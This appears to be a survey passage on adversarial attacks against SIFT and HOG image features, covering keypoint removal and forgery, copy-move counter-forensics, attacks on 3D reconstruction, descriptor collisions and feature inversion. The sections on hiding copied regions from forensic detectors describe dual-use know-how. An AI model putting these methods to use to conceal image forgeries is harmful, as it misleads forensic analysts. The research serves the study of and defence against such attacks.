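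The system found the original every time. Stronger attacks lowered the original's matching score, but it stayed above the score of the best wrong picture. At the strongest setting, the attack removed an average of 871 of a picture's 1,034 keypoints (84%) at a PSNR of 32.4 dB. But the altered pictures also had an average of 605 new keypoints, so the total fell only by about a quarter, to 768. Hsu and colleagues had counted only the keypoints that disappeared.

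New keypoints appeared because the patch made a large change in a small area, which created artefacts, and some of these were local peaks. In effect, the attack moved most keypoints a short distance instead of removing them. The new keypoints were at the same scale as the old ones and, on average, 3.2 times that scale away. SIFT computes a descriptor from the whole region around a keypoint, so two keypoints close together share most of that region and have similar descriptors. Do and colleagues checked this by shifting keypoints artificially and measuring how fast the descriptors changed. Keypoints at larger scales had to move further for their descriptors to change by the same amount, because their regions are bigger. The researchers concluded that an attacker would have to move a keypoint a long way, or to a different scale, to prevent a match.

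The attack may also have failed because many of the original keypoints remained. Even the strongest attack left an average of 163 in place, and three correct matches can be enough in Lowe's version of the search, so it might well have failed even if none of the new keypoints had matched. Do and colleagues expected that attacks on other parts of the system might succeed, provided that the attacker kept track of the new keypoints, and they did not conclude that SIFT was secure.

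### Attacks that forge keypoints or turn them

The Rennes group reported such attacks in another 2010 paper, *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*. CBIR, or content-based image retrieval, is search by picture instead of by keyword. The attacks that worked removed keypoints and forged new ones at the same time. The group tested several combinations on 100,000 pictures with a state-of-the-art search system and found that they could conceal images from it.

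*Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2013) describes a better way to remove a keypoint, using a patch that lowers the response there below SIFT's contrast threshold while distorting the picture as little as possible. Because the response is a weighted sum of pixels, the calculation is the same as for moving an input across a linear classifier's boundary. In both cases, the shortest change is proportional to the weights.

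Hsu and colleagues' 2009 patch did almost the opposite. Suppose a filter covers two pixels, with weights of 1 and 0.1, and the attacker wants to lower the response by 1. If both pixels contribute equally, as in the patch, they must change by 0.5 and 5. The shortest change with the same effect is about 0.99 and 0.10, which is about a fifth as long. The 2009 method put most of its distortion at the edge of the filter, where a given change affects the response least.

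Reversing the same calculation forges a keypoint by raising a response that was just below the threshold. A forged keypoint has no counterpart in the original picture and can match keypoints in unrelated pictures. The group also used light local smoothing, which flattens the small peaks that SIFT detects.

Nine years later, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2019) independently tested these methods on searches for landmarks in Oxford and Paris, using 55 query pictures for each city and collections of 5,063 and 6,412 images. Its SIFT system assigned each descriptor to one of 20,000 typical patterns, called visual words, and compared pictures by the words they shared. The table gives mean average precision, a percentage that summarizes how high the right pictures rank in the results. Image quality is measured by structural similarity, where 1 means the images are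 identical.

| Change to the query picture | Oxford, search accuracy | Paris, search accuracy | Image quality (Oxford / Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 45.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Minimum-distortion removal only | 53.8 | 44.5 | not reported |
| Forging only | 54.2 | 42.4 | not reported |
| Removal and smoothing | 42.5 | 32.8 | 0.915 / 0.952 |
| Smoothing and forging | 41.2 | 29.9 | 0.917 / 0.953 |
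| Change designed for a neural network | 40.9 | 39.2 | 0.738 / 0.727 |

Removing keypoints without smoothing made almost no difference, which agrees with the failed replication of 2010. The combinations cut accuracy by between a fifth and a third, but the system still found many of the right pictures. Liu and colleagues searched for other photographs of the same building, while the Rennes group searched for the exact picture it had altered. Near-identical copies share far more keypoints than different photographs of a building do, so the figures do not measure how often the attacks would hide a pirated copy.

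A search system that used a neural network lost much more accuracy. Liu and colleagues altered pictures to move their network features as far as possible from the original values, and accuracy on Oxford fell from 78 to 4. The same change also reduced the accuracy of SIFT search (last row of the table), even though the attack had never used SIFT. This looks like a transfer attack, though heavier distortion could also explain the drop. The altered pictures were visibly worse than those from the SIFT attacks, and Liu and colleagues did not test SIFT search with random noise of the same strength.

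They did run the random-noise control on two other hand-crafted descriptors, which summarise a whole picture instead of its keypoints. GIST, which describes a scene's overall layout, did no worse under the network attack than under random noise. But for CEDD, which records colour and edge texture, accuracy on whole Oxford pictures dropped from 10.8 to 2.5 under the attack and only to 10.7 under noise that damaged image quality slightly more. CEDD was already a poor search method, but this is still fairly good evidence that a change made to attack a network can harm a hand-crafted descriptor more than the size of the change would explain.

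In 2012 the Rennes group changed the orientation of keypoints while leaving them in place. SIFT finds a keypoint's orientation by sorting the edge directions around it into 36 bins of 10 degrees and taking the fullest. If a small change makes another bin the fullest, the whole descriptor turns with it and no longer resembles the stored one. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* describes how the group used a support vector machine to learn which patches would cause such a turn, although the search system itself still had no classifier. Tests with 100,000 pictures again confirmed that the attack lowered the number of matches.

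Some search systems also check whether the matched keypoints fit together geometrically. In *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications*, the group attacked such a system by placing the picture to be hidden inside another one. Ordinary picture-in-picture edits were already among the hardest distortions for image search, and the researchers tailored theirs to the system's weak points. The attack worked on 100,000 pictures, but the edit is plainly visible, so this is an evasion attack only in the broad sense.

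Perceptual hashing, a related way to recognise copies, reduces a picture to a short code that should stay the same after ordinary processing such as compression. *On security threats for robust perceptual hashing* reports practical attacks on two types of hash, one protected by a secret key and one computed from the picture's salient points. Hsu and colleagues likewise defeated a hash meant to reveal tampering. Do and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, but they thought keypoint removal might work better against some hashes than it had against image search.

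### Hiding copied regions from forensic analysts

In copy-move forgery, a forger copies one region of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture to cover something up or duplicate an object. SIFT is good at exposing this because the two regions have nearly the same descriptors. The detector that Amerini and colleagues set out to defeat compares every keypoint with all the others in the picture. It accepts a match if the nearest descriptor is less than 0.6 times as far away as the second nearest, then groups the matched keypoints by position. It reports a forgery if at least four matched pairs link two groups.

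The forger has an easier task than someone hiding a picture from a search engine, who cannot alter the engine's stored copy. The forger can alter both regions and run the detector to see which keypoints match. Removing one keypoint breaks a matched pair, and the forger only has to leave fewer than four pairs.

Earlier attacks had removed keypoints but considerably degraded the image. In 2012, Caldelli and other researchers in Florence and Siena tried to remove all the keypoints by warping the picture slightly in many places. Amerini and colleagues then developed a method that classifies each keypoint by whether the brightness histogram of the surrounding pixels has one peak, two, or more. It attacks the picture in up to 40 rounds. During about the first third of them, it lightly blurs the area around every keypoint. It then treats the surviving keypoints more strongly, applying the Rennes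 group's minimum-distortion patch to some and blending a similar-looking, keypoint-free piece of another picture into the area around the others. Repeating the process also removes keypoints that the attack creates by accident, the problem that defeated the 2009 attack, because they become targets in the next round.

A richly textured area without any keypoints looks suspicious to an analyst, so Amerini and colleagues looked for ways to add false keypoints after removing the real ones, without restoring the matches. They compared five methods on 1,338 colour pictures from which they had already removed keypoints. Three were contrast or edge enhancement techniques from ordinary photo processing, one was the Rennes forging method, and one was a stronger blur, since a wide blur can create keypoints even though a light one removes them. The average injection rate, which excludes keypoints that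 survived the removal, ranged from 11% for one of the contrast methods to 28% for the blur.

In one example, a picture of a building had 73 keypoints before the attack, none after removal and 35 after injection. Twelve of the new keypoints matched keypoints in the original picture, but only one of these matches linked the same place in both pictures. The false keypoints could hide the removal and also mislead an analyst.

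Amerini and colleagues also tried the full procedure on two forgeries. In one, they had copied a church window onto another part of the façade. The detector found the copy before the attack, but found no matches after they removed keypoints, or after they then put three back. In the other, which duplicated a statue, two matches remained after removal and three after injection, one short of the detector's threshold. The attack is therefore possible, but two images are too few to tell how reliable it is.

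Forensic researchers responded with programs that detect keypoint removal even after injection. In *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo (2015) therefore returned to the Rennes group's idea of turning keypoints. They cut hundreds of thousands of small patches, each containing one keypoint, from other photographs and recorded each keypoint's orientation. To break a match, they replaced the area around one of its keypoints with a similar patch whose orientation differed by about 10 degrees, or one bin.

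With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the attack left about 82% of the keypoints in ten realistic forgeries but only 5.5% of the matches. Six forgeries had no matches left, and two had between one and three. The remaining two had six each, more than the four that the earlier detector required, so the attack would probably have hidden the other eight from that detector.

### How small the changes were

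PSNR over a whole picture understates the distortion from these attacks, because most of them change only the areas around keypoints and the average includes the untouched pixels. In tests by Caldelli and colleagues on 130 pictures, one version of their attack had a PSNR of 51.5 dB over the full picture but 36.2 dB within the altered patches. These figures correspond to typical changes of 0.7 and 4 grey levels. For the Rennes group's orientation attack of 2012, Caldelli and colleagues give a local PSNR of 23.8 dB, or about 16 grey levels.

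If a modern attack on a network changes every pixel by the full budget of 8/255, the PSNR is about 30 dB, lower than the 32.4 dB of the strongest attack that Do and colleagues repeated. The SIFT attack is smaller by that measure, but its changes are less evenly spread, and some pixels change by tens of grey levels, which exceeds the modern budget. Do and colleagues described strong visual distortion around the keypoint that they examined, and Liu and colleagues saw artefacts in enlarged details of their altered pictures. People would still describe the pictures in the same way, so the better attacks of this period meet the looser definition of an adversarial example, but not the stricter one, in which a person can hardly see the change.

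The attacks also exploit parts of SIFT that a HOG detector does not have. A small change to the image can remove a SIFT descriptor if its keypoint is near the contrast threshold, or completely change the descriptor's orientation if two orientation bins are nearly tied. HOG describes every cell in the window and does not align the descriptor to a dominant direction, so an attacker has no keypoints to remove and no orientation to change. The experiments show that an informed attacker could break matching based on hand-crafted features, but they are not evidence that small changes could make a linear SVM on HOG misclassify a pedestrian.

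### From image search to 3D reconstruction

Huang, Liang and Gong (2018) extended this work to commercial search in *Fooling Image Search Engine*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON China. They combined the Rennes group's removal method with new ways to inject keypoints, and also attacked SURF, a keypoint method similar to SIFT. One of their methods surrounded the picture with a plainly visible frame full of artificial keypoints. They reported that they could evade both the image-indexing engine VisualIndex and Google's image search. The Google result is only weak evidence about SIFT, because outsiders did not know how the service recognised pictures. Liu and colleagues assumed a year later that it used a neural network.

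Computer vision researchers came to the subject separately, largely unaware of the forensic work. *Kornia* (2019), which introduced a software library for image processing, reports that its authors knew of no attack on local feature matching. *A survey on Kornia* (Riba, Shi and colleagues, 2020) cites only one, *Adversarial examples for handcrafted features*, which Anjum, Ali and Hussain presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2019. That attack places patches of noise where the keypoint filter responds most strongly, so that two pictures of the same scene no longer match.

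Riba and colleagues attempted the reverse, which was to make two unrelated pictures match. Their library can compute gradients through a keypoint detector and the SIFT descriptor, so they could use the kind of white-box attack common against networks. They chose a geometric relation between the two pictures and adjusted the pixels of both to minimise

location error + α · descriptor error + β · change to the pictures.

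The location term moves keypoints to positions that fit the chosen relation. The descriptor term makes the two descriptors in each pair more similar to each other than either is to the closest descriptor outside the pair, and the last term keeps the images close to the originals. The resulting matches passed a geometric check. Riba and colleagues showed only one pair of images and described the changes as "not quite imperceptible", since they wanted to demonstrate the software rather than a minimal attack. The result is still direct evidence that an attacker can use gradients through SIFT's histograms to create a false match.

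Attacks designed for learned keypoints seem to affect SIFT less. In *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) pasted pairs of patches into pictures to confuse SuperPoint, a neural network that finds and describes keypoints. They measured how often a program could work out the geometric relation between two views to within 3 pixels. The best patch lowered SuperPoint's score from 0.51 to 0.33, but SIFT's only from 0.59 to 0.55. The patches were conspicuous, and a plain chessboard worked at least as well on SIFT as a patch optimised for SuperPoint. In *SIFT-Graph*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) use SIFT keypoints to defend networks, arguing that these are more stable than raw pixels under attack, though this may not hold when the attack is designed for SIFT.

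Two attacks from 2026 target matching in 3D reconstruction, where SIFT is still common. Programs such as COLMAP match keypoints across many photographs of a scene to work out where the camera was for each one. Other software then builds a 3D model from the photographs and camera positions. *PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop people from making such models without permission. It adds a small chessboard pattern to the same corner of every photograph. The pattern produces strong keypoints that match perfectly from one picture to the next, as if part of the scene had stayed still in the frame while the camera moved. These matches conflict with the real ones, so the program misplaces the camera.

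A 12 by 12 pixel pattern in 800 by 800 pixel pictures reduced the structural similarity between the 3D model's views and the photographs from 0.97 to 0.79. Larger patterns did little more damage. Squares of 4 pixels worked best, while squares of 1 or 2 pixels had little effect because the keypoint detector often missed them. Wadekar and colleagues call the pattern imperceptible and report a PSNR of 39 dB. It is easy to overlook in a corner, but it is not faint. It covers only about 0.02% of the picture, so a PSNR of 39 dB corresponds to a typical change of around 190 grey levels inside the pattern.

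Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *PoInit-of-View*, kept to a modern perturbation budget of 16/255 per pixel. They altered some photographs of a scene so that the edges around a given point no longer looked alike from one view to another. COLMAP does not provide gradients, so they computed the changes with PGD on a substitute model and then ran unmodified COLMAP on the resulting photographs. COLMAP could place far fewer photographs, and the 3D models became much worse, including models made by software that the attack had not used.

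Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that different edges must lead to different descriptors. They assume that the distance between two descriptors is at least some fixed multiple of the difference between the edges. SIFT does not satisfy this in general, because its normalisation gives nearly the same descriptor when all the edges in a patch become twice as strong. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, and show that changes no larger than those commonly allowed in attacks on networks can disrupt a working system that relies on hand-crafted keypoints.

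## Different images with the same HOG descriptor

Since HOG has no keypoints, an attacker has to change the edge strengths and directions that go into each cell's histogram. On a plain grey patch, for example, some pixel changes leave the edge strengths and directions unchanged, while others of the same size replace almost everything in the histogram.

### Two patterns of stripes

In a patch that brightens by one grey level per pixel from left to right, every pixel's right neighbour is 2 levels brighter than its left one, and its upper and lower neighbours are equal. The edge strength is therefore 2 everywhere, and the direction is 0 degrees.

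Adding horizontal stripes one pixel high to the image, raising every other row by 3 levels and lowering the rows in between by 3, leaves the HOG descriptor exactly the same. The vertical difference at a pixel compares the rows above and below it, which have changed by the same amount, so it is still zero. The horizontal difference stays at 2 because the left and right neighbours lie in the same row. Stripes of 50 levels, which anyone could see, would also leave the descriptor unchanged, provided that no pixel had to go beyond black or white. So would vertical stripes or a checkerboard, since in each of these patterns pixels two apart change by the same amount.

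Stripes two pixels high, which change the rows by +3, +3, -3, -3 and so on, have a very different effect. The rows above and below each pixel change in opposite directions, so the vertical difference becomes 6 or -6. The edge direction turns from 0 degrees to about 72 or 108, and the edge strength rises from 2 to about 6.3. Before the change, each pixel split its strength evenly between the bins at 10 and 170 degrees, on either side of zero. Afterwards those bins are empty, and nearly all the strength goes to the bins at 70 and 110, with a little at 90. If a whole block looks like this, then although no pixel changed by more than 3 levels, the block's normalised lists before and after the change are about 1.41 apart, the greatest possible distance between two lists of length 1 with no negative numbers.

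The same stripes have almost no effect on a strong edge. Where the horizontal difference is 100, a vertical difference of 6 rotates the gradient by only 3.4 degrees. The rotation is one way in half of the rows and the other way in the rest, so the small shifts between bins nearly cancel within a cell.

Normalisation makes the stripes affect the faint patch so much. It scales faint and strong blocks to about the same length, so it enlarges everything in a faint block, including the stripes. The stripes add a difference of 6 in both patches, but the edge is 2 in the faint patch and 100 in the strong one, so the stripes are fifty times larger relative to the edge in the faint patch.

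The small constant that prevents division by zero could limit this effect in nearly flat blocks, but it seems to matter little in ordinary pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a neural network to rebuild photographs from their HOG descriptors. Multiplying a picture's pixel values by 0.1 before computing HOG, which makes every edge ten times fainter, hardly changed the rebuilt picture.

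Random changes of 3 levels up or down would also disturb the faint patch, but they would spread the edge strength over most of the nine bins, while the stripes put nearly all of it into two. Someone who knows the detector's weights can choose a pattern that fills the bins where it will do the most harm. The effect also depends on the size at which the detector examines the picture. If the program shrinks the patch to half size by averaging neighbouring pixels, the stripes either become one pixel high and cancel, or average out to nothing.

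### Giving one picture another picture's descriptor

With one-pixel stripes and photographic negatives, two versions of the same picture share a descriptor. It would be more serious if pictures of different things shared one, because a detector would have to give them the same label. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) asked how large the set of images with the same HOG descriptor is and whether they all show the same kind of object. They also asked whether any that show something different look like random noise that no real scene would produce.

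Their method alters a target image until its HOG representation matches that of a source image, while keeping the target's original appearance. The researchers called the result an impostor. They described the set of images with matching HOG representations as a "metameric class", after the term in colour vision for physically different mixtures of light that look the same.

Tatu and colleagues made two distinct images share a HOG representation when the patches used to compute HOG barely overlapped. The method became less successful as the overlap increased. They presented the work as a step towards a sampling theorem for HOG, which would specify how densely one has to measure an image for the descriptor to determine it uniquely.

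In the standard pedestrian detector, neighbouring blocks share half their area. The result is therefore good evidence about a HOG with little or no overlap, such as Chiu and Fritz's simplified version, but much weaker evidence about the HOG that most detectors used. Detectors used overlapping blocks because the tests in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* had shown that they improved accuracy, but the overlap may also have made it harder to construct different images with the same descriptor.

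One reason is that overlapping blocks constrain the relative contrast of different parts of the picture. When blocks do not overlap, normalisation removes the contrast of each one separately, so an impostor can be faint in one block and strong in the next without changing the descriptor. Overlapping blocks share cells, and the values of those cells show how the contrast of one block compares with that of its neighbour.

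However, the trend does not show that standard HOG is free of such collisions. The pedestrian window has 8,192 pixels but only 1,152 histogram entries before normalisation. Without overlap, its 32 blocks would impose about 1,120 conditions on the pixels (35 per block, because scaling to a fixed length removes one degree of freedom from the block's 36 numbers). With overlap there are about 1,151, since only the overall contrast remains free. Either way, there are far more pixels than conditions. This count doesn't prove that a suitable impostor exists, because the conditions are not linear, pixel values have limits, and the image must also keep its appearance. It therefore remains unclear whether the 2011 method failed because there were no impostors or because it could not find them.

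Adding one-pixel stripes to an image doesn't change the edge strength or direction that HOG computes at any pixel, so the striped and original images have the same descriptor regardless of how the blocks are arranged or how much they overlap.

Tatu and colleagues reported results for descriptors, not for detector outputs. But if the source image showed a pedestrian and the target image an empty street, any detector that recognised the pedestrian from their shared HOG representation alone would also detect a person in the street image.

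### Rebuilding pictures from their descriptors

In the same year, other researchers found what looks like the opposite, that a descriptor is enough to recover most of what a picture shows. They used feature inversion, the search for an image that produces a given descriptor. In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011) started from the output of ordinary image-indexing software, which consisted of SIFT descriptors and the position and shape of the region each one described. For each descriptor, they found a patch with a similar descriptor in a database of other photographs and warped it to fit the region. They then stitched the patches together and filled the parts without texture by smooth interpolation.

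People could usually tell from the reconstruction what the original picture showed. Weinzaepfel and colleagues concluded that this was a privacy risk, because companies that handed over only the descriptors of their photographs for indexing were in effect handing over the photographs.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, did the same for HOG in order to find out why object detectors made such strange mistakes. Their main method uses two dictionaries of about a thousand elements each, learned together from about a million image patches. One dictionary, U, contains small pieces of picture, and the other, V, contains the corresponding pieces of HOG descriptor. The method represents a picture x and its descriptor y with the same list of coefficients α:

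x = Uα and y = Vα.

To invert a descriptor, the program searches for a combination of a few HOG pieces that approximates it, then combines the matching picture pieces in the same proportions. This takes less than two seconds. The rebuilt picture is always a mixture of pieces learned from real photographs, so it is easy to interpret but tends to look like a photograph of something.

To test the inversions, Vondrick and colleagues showed people reconstructions of 2,000 windows that each contained an object, and asked them to choose among 20 categories. People chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. When they saw the usual drawings of HOG, which are grids of small black-and-white strokes, they were right 19% of the time. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT did only slightly better with these drawings, at 23%. Developers had been looking at such drawings for years,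 so they had a poor idea of how much information their descriptors contained.

Inverting the HOG descriptor of one photograph shows the effect of normalisation. In the photograph, a man stands in a room so dark that the background looks black. The version rebuilt from HOG also shows the structure of the wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him. Their edges were in the original pixel values but too faint for a person to notice, and normalisation raised them to the strength of ordinary edges. An attacker could add equally faint edges to the dark part of a picture, and normalisation would strengthen them too.

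### False alarms that look right after inversion

Vondrick and colleagues then inverted the HOG descriptors of some of the deformable part model's highest-scoring false alarms. The detector had reported a car in a patch of sea water, chairs in pictures of buses, and people in pictures of cherries. These mistakes are hard to explain from the photographs, but in the rebuilt pictures the sea water looks like a car, and the false people and chairs are hard to tell from real ones. They concluded that "the features are to blame", and that neither a better learning algorithm nor more training data was likely to remove these errors.

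These photographs were unaltered, so the mistakes are ordinary false alarms, not adversarial examples. They are also not exact descriptor collisions. The descriptors of the sea water and a real car may look alike to a person after inversion but still differ in ways a better classifier could use.

Picking the windows with the highest scores also selects for descriptors that look like the object after inversion, because a linear detector gives high scores to descriptors that resemble its template, and the template resembles the object. This happens even if the detector overlooked other information that would have ruled out the object.

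The inversions were rather inaccurate. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) rebuilt 100 photographs from their HOG descriptors and computed HOG again on the results. With the method of Vondrick and colleagues, the average distance between the new and original descriptors was 66% of the distance between the descriptors of two different photographs. With Mahendran and Vedaldi's own method, it was 28%. So if the older method rebuilds sea water as a picture that looks like a car, the picture's descriptor may not be close to the water's.

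Vondrick and colleagues also ran a larger study in which people acted as the detector. They collected about 5,000 windows per category from the DPM's top detections, about 20% of which contained the object. People saw each window only as a picture rebuilt from HOG and answered yes or no to whether it showed the object. Each window's score was the average answer of 25 people. For chairs, the researchers repeated the study with the original photographs. The table gives average precision, where 1 is perfect.

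| Category | People shown rebuilt HOG | DPM | People shown the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |

People shown the photographs recognised chairs almost perfectly, but those shown images rebuilt from HOG made many mistakes. Much of what distinguishes a chair from other things had therefore disappeared somewhere between the photograph and the rebuilt image. Vondrick and colleagues attributed the loss to HOG. Because they regarded people as an ideal learning algorithm, they also concluded that the DPM probably performed close to the best that HOG allows.

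The DPM did better than the human judges on cars and people, so the descriptor contained more information than the judges were using. This counts against treating human performance as a limit. The researchers suggested that the judges did worse on "person" because people are good at imagining human figures in abstract drawings. This explanation is plausible, but an ideal learner would not imagine figures in this way. On cats, the judges did much better than the DPM, which suggests that the DPM could have improved considerably without any change to HOG.

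Later inversions also showed that HOG keeps more information than the judges could see. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared rebuilt pictures with the originals pixel by pixel, again relative to the typical distance between two different photographs. The error was 0.61 for the method of Vondrick and colleagues, 0.63 for that of Mahendran and Vedaldi, and 0.24 for their own network. Their network had an advantage because they had trained it to minimise this error. It had also learned what photographs usually look like, and could often restore the colour of grass and sky although it received no colour information. Even so, people who saw these sharper pictures might well have scored higher than 0.63 on chairs. The gap between 0.63 and 0.96 therefore includes both information that HOG discards and information that the inversion failed to recover.

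All the windows in the study came from the DPM, so the figures exclude objects it missed altogether and cannot be compared with its results in ordinary contests.

### Whether more training data would have helped

No amount of training can separate two images with exactly the same descriptor, though it might separate images whose descriptors are merely similar. Two groups trained HOG detectors on far more data than usual, so their results can be used to test the prediction that neither more data nor better learning would help.

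Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, collected about ten times as many pictures as the PASCAL contest provided for 11 of its categories. Their basic detector was a set of rigid HOG templates, each a linear SVM trained on one group of similar examples, such as buses seen from the front. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably at around 10 templates with around 100 training examples each. It still rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of examples, but even at the fastest rate, for motorbikes, reaching an average precision of 95% would have taken about a trillion examples. This supports the view that more data would do little to improve a detector of the same design.

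The other half of the prediction, that a better learning algorithm would not help either, turned out to be wrong. The best set of rigid templates, trained on 900 faces, detected faces with an average precision of 76%. A part model trained on fewer than 200 faces reached 91%, although it used the same HOG features and also scored each arrangement of parts with a weighted sum. Its training labels were more detailed, because people had marked the positions of facial features such as the eyes and mouth. When Zhu and colleagues restricted this model to arrangements of parts from its training pictures, it reached 85%. The gain therefore came partly from sharing parts among templates and partly from combining them in new ways. For buses, part models trained without marked part positions raised the average precision from 56% to 63% or 64%.

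Zhu and colleagues also found that training a template on all the available faces could make it worse than training it on a subset. A single HOG template trained on faces from all angles misclassified 900 images in its own training set, while one trained with the same features on only the frontal faces misclassified 470 of the same images. A linear SVM's penalty grows without limit as an example falls further on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few unusual faces can pull the template away from a setting that works for most of the others.

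Vondrick worked on both studies, and the later one describes the ceiling on rigid templates as "not a limitation of the feature space". But Zhu and colleagues measured overall accuracy and did not check whether particular errors, such as the car in the sea, disappeared.

Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015), in *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, extended the test to DPMs with large training sets. They assembled pictures with about 26,000 cars and 12,000 horses, roughly 15 times as many training pictures as PASCAL offered. A DPM with four components soon stopped improving as data was added, and a car detector trained on all the data was only 1% better than one trained on a third of it. With the full data, accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of components to 16 for cars and 10 for horses. With 30 components, the detector overfitted and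 did worse than with four.

They also tested a detector with a separate linear SVM for every training object, each using a rigid HOG template. It kept improving as the data grew, and the share of objects it found rose by more than 20% for both classes. But it was still less accurate than the DPM, with average precision of 53% against 69% for cars and 40% against 65% for horses.

Modolo and colleagues removed some false alarms without changing the HOG detector. They trained a second program to predict from the whole picture where the object was likely to be, and lowered the scores of detections in unlikely places. This raised average precision by about 2 percentage points for cars and 1 for horses. Using the surroundings may sometimes prevent errors like the car in the sea, even when the window is ambiguous.

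Vondrick and colleagues correctly predicted that more data alone would do little for the detectors of 2013, but they were too pessimistic about better learning on the same features. False alarms that better training can remove come at least partly from the classifier, not only from the descriptor, which matters when comparing them with adversarial examples.

### How both results can be true

Inversion suggests that a HOG descriptor contains enough information to show what was in the picture. Yet Tatu and colleagues had shown that, with little overlap, a picture of something else can have the same descriptor. Mahendran and Vedaldi addressed this apparent contradiction by explaining that such collisions require adding structured, rapidly varying noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. An inversion method that searches for natural images will therefore not return these altered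 pictures, even if there are many of them.

Their own method shows how this works. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise

descriptor error + penalty for extreme pixel values + penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels.

This requires the gradient of HOG, which they obtained by writing HOG as a neural network. The last penalty favours smooth images, because most of a natural image is fairly smooth. In their HOG experiments, it sums the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below.

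The penalty for the plain grey patch is 1 per pixel, because each pixel differs from its right-hand neighbour by 1 and is equal to the pixel below. Adding one-pixel stripes of +3 and -3 makes each pixel differ from the one below by 6, which raises the penalty to 1 + 36 = 37. The method would therefore choose the plain patch, although the striped patch has the same HOG descriptor.

Vondrick and colleagues had also tried searching for a matching image by following the gradient, but got poor results. They suspected that HOG was too sensitive to noise and that the search kept getting stuck. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed their success to the smoothness penalty and to computing the gradient properly.

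The version of HOG used in the DPM assigns each pixel's whole edge strength to a single direction bin, so a slight turn near the border between two bins moves all of it to the other bin. When Mahendran and Vedaldi split the edge strength between neighbouring bins, as the original HOG does, the descriptor error fell from 28% to 11%. Dense SIFT, which computes SIFT descriptors on a regular grid instead of at keypoints, had about the same error as this modified HOG but gave more detailed pictures. They attributed the difference in detail to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image.

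Inversion methods that search for several natural images with the same descriptor tend to find similar ones. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of their earlier work, added a term that favors images that differ from those already found. From the descriptor of a picture of a man, the program produced versions in which his head and an edge in the background moved slightly. HOG is designed to tolerate small shifts, so collisions of this kind are intended.

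Mahendran and Vedaldi likened the result of Tatu and colleagues to that of Szegedy and colleagues, who had changed the answers of neural networks with hardly visible noise. They called the two effects symmetric. In both, adding a carefully built pattern to a picture changes its representation or label to that of something else but leaves it looking the same to people. They overstated the older result, however, when they wrote that Tatu and colleagues could make any two images look nearly identical "in SIFT space", whereas the 2011 study reported success for HOG with minimal overlap and growing failure as the overlap increased.

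The explanation is logically convincing, and the stripes are a small example of it, but the direct evidence comes mainly from neural networks. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the smoothness penalty for a network, they obtained pictures that closely matched its representation but hardly resembled natural images. For HOG, they reported only that a weaker penalty left visible artefacts, and they did not try to construct a different-looking image with the same descriptor.

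Natural images rarely contain such noise, so a camera is unlikely to produce a matching image by accident, but a person can still make one by editing a file. Someone who only wants to mislead the detector has an easier task than Tatu and colleagues set themselves. An image has to match all 3,780 numbers in the pedestrian window to share another picture's descriptor, but it only has to move one weighted sum of those numbers across a threshold to mislead the detector.

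## Computing the gradient of HOG and attacking classical detectors directly

For a linear SVM on HOG, the weights give the direction in which changing the descriptor lowers the score fastest. An attacker can edit only the image's pixels, so they must find pixel changes that move the descriptor in that direction.

### Descriptors that no picture has

A classifier that works on raw pixels does not pose this problem. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) again describes the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s, where any list of 784 values between black and white is a valid picture, so the attacker can change each pixel directly according to its weight.

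With overlapping blocks, by contrast, most lists of 3,780 numbers are not the HOG descriptor of any picture. A cell in the middle of the pedestrian window appears in four blocks, and the four copies of its histogram are scaled differently but have the same proportions. If the bin at 50 degrees holds twice as much as the bin at 70 in one copy, it does so in all four. The SVM has separate weights for each copy, so changing the descriptor in the direction of those weights might require a ratio of 3 to 1 in one block and 1 to 1 in the next, which no picture can produce. Changing one pixel also alters the brightness differences at its four neighbours, which may lie in different cells, so a change meant for one cell can affect others.

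An attacker can avoid this problem by aiming for the descriptor of a real photograph, since at least one picture has it. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018) describes such an attack on image-editing detectors. The attacker adjusts the edited picture until its features are close to those of the unedited original, while keeping the change to the pixels below a limit. This works but is slow, because the program must recompute the features at every step. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead aim for the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary. That target is closer, but there may be no picture with exactly those features.

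The alternative is to calculate how the score responds to each pixel, which requires the gradient of the descriptor.

### HOG as a neural network

Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained this gradient for their inversions by rebuilding HOG and dense SIFT from convolutional neural network layers, which network-training software can already differentiate. They set all the filters by hand to reproduce the existing programs, so no training was needed. For HOG, they reproduced the DPM's version.

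The first layer measures how much of each edge points in each of K directions around the full circle, with K = 18 for HOG and 8 for SIFT. If Gx and Gy are the horizontal and vertical brightness differences at a pixel, the filter for direction k computes

Gₖ = cos(2πk/K) · Gx + sin(2πk/K) · Gy.

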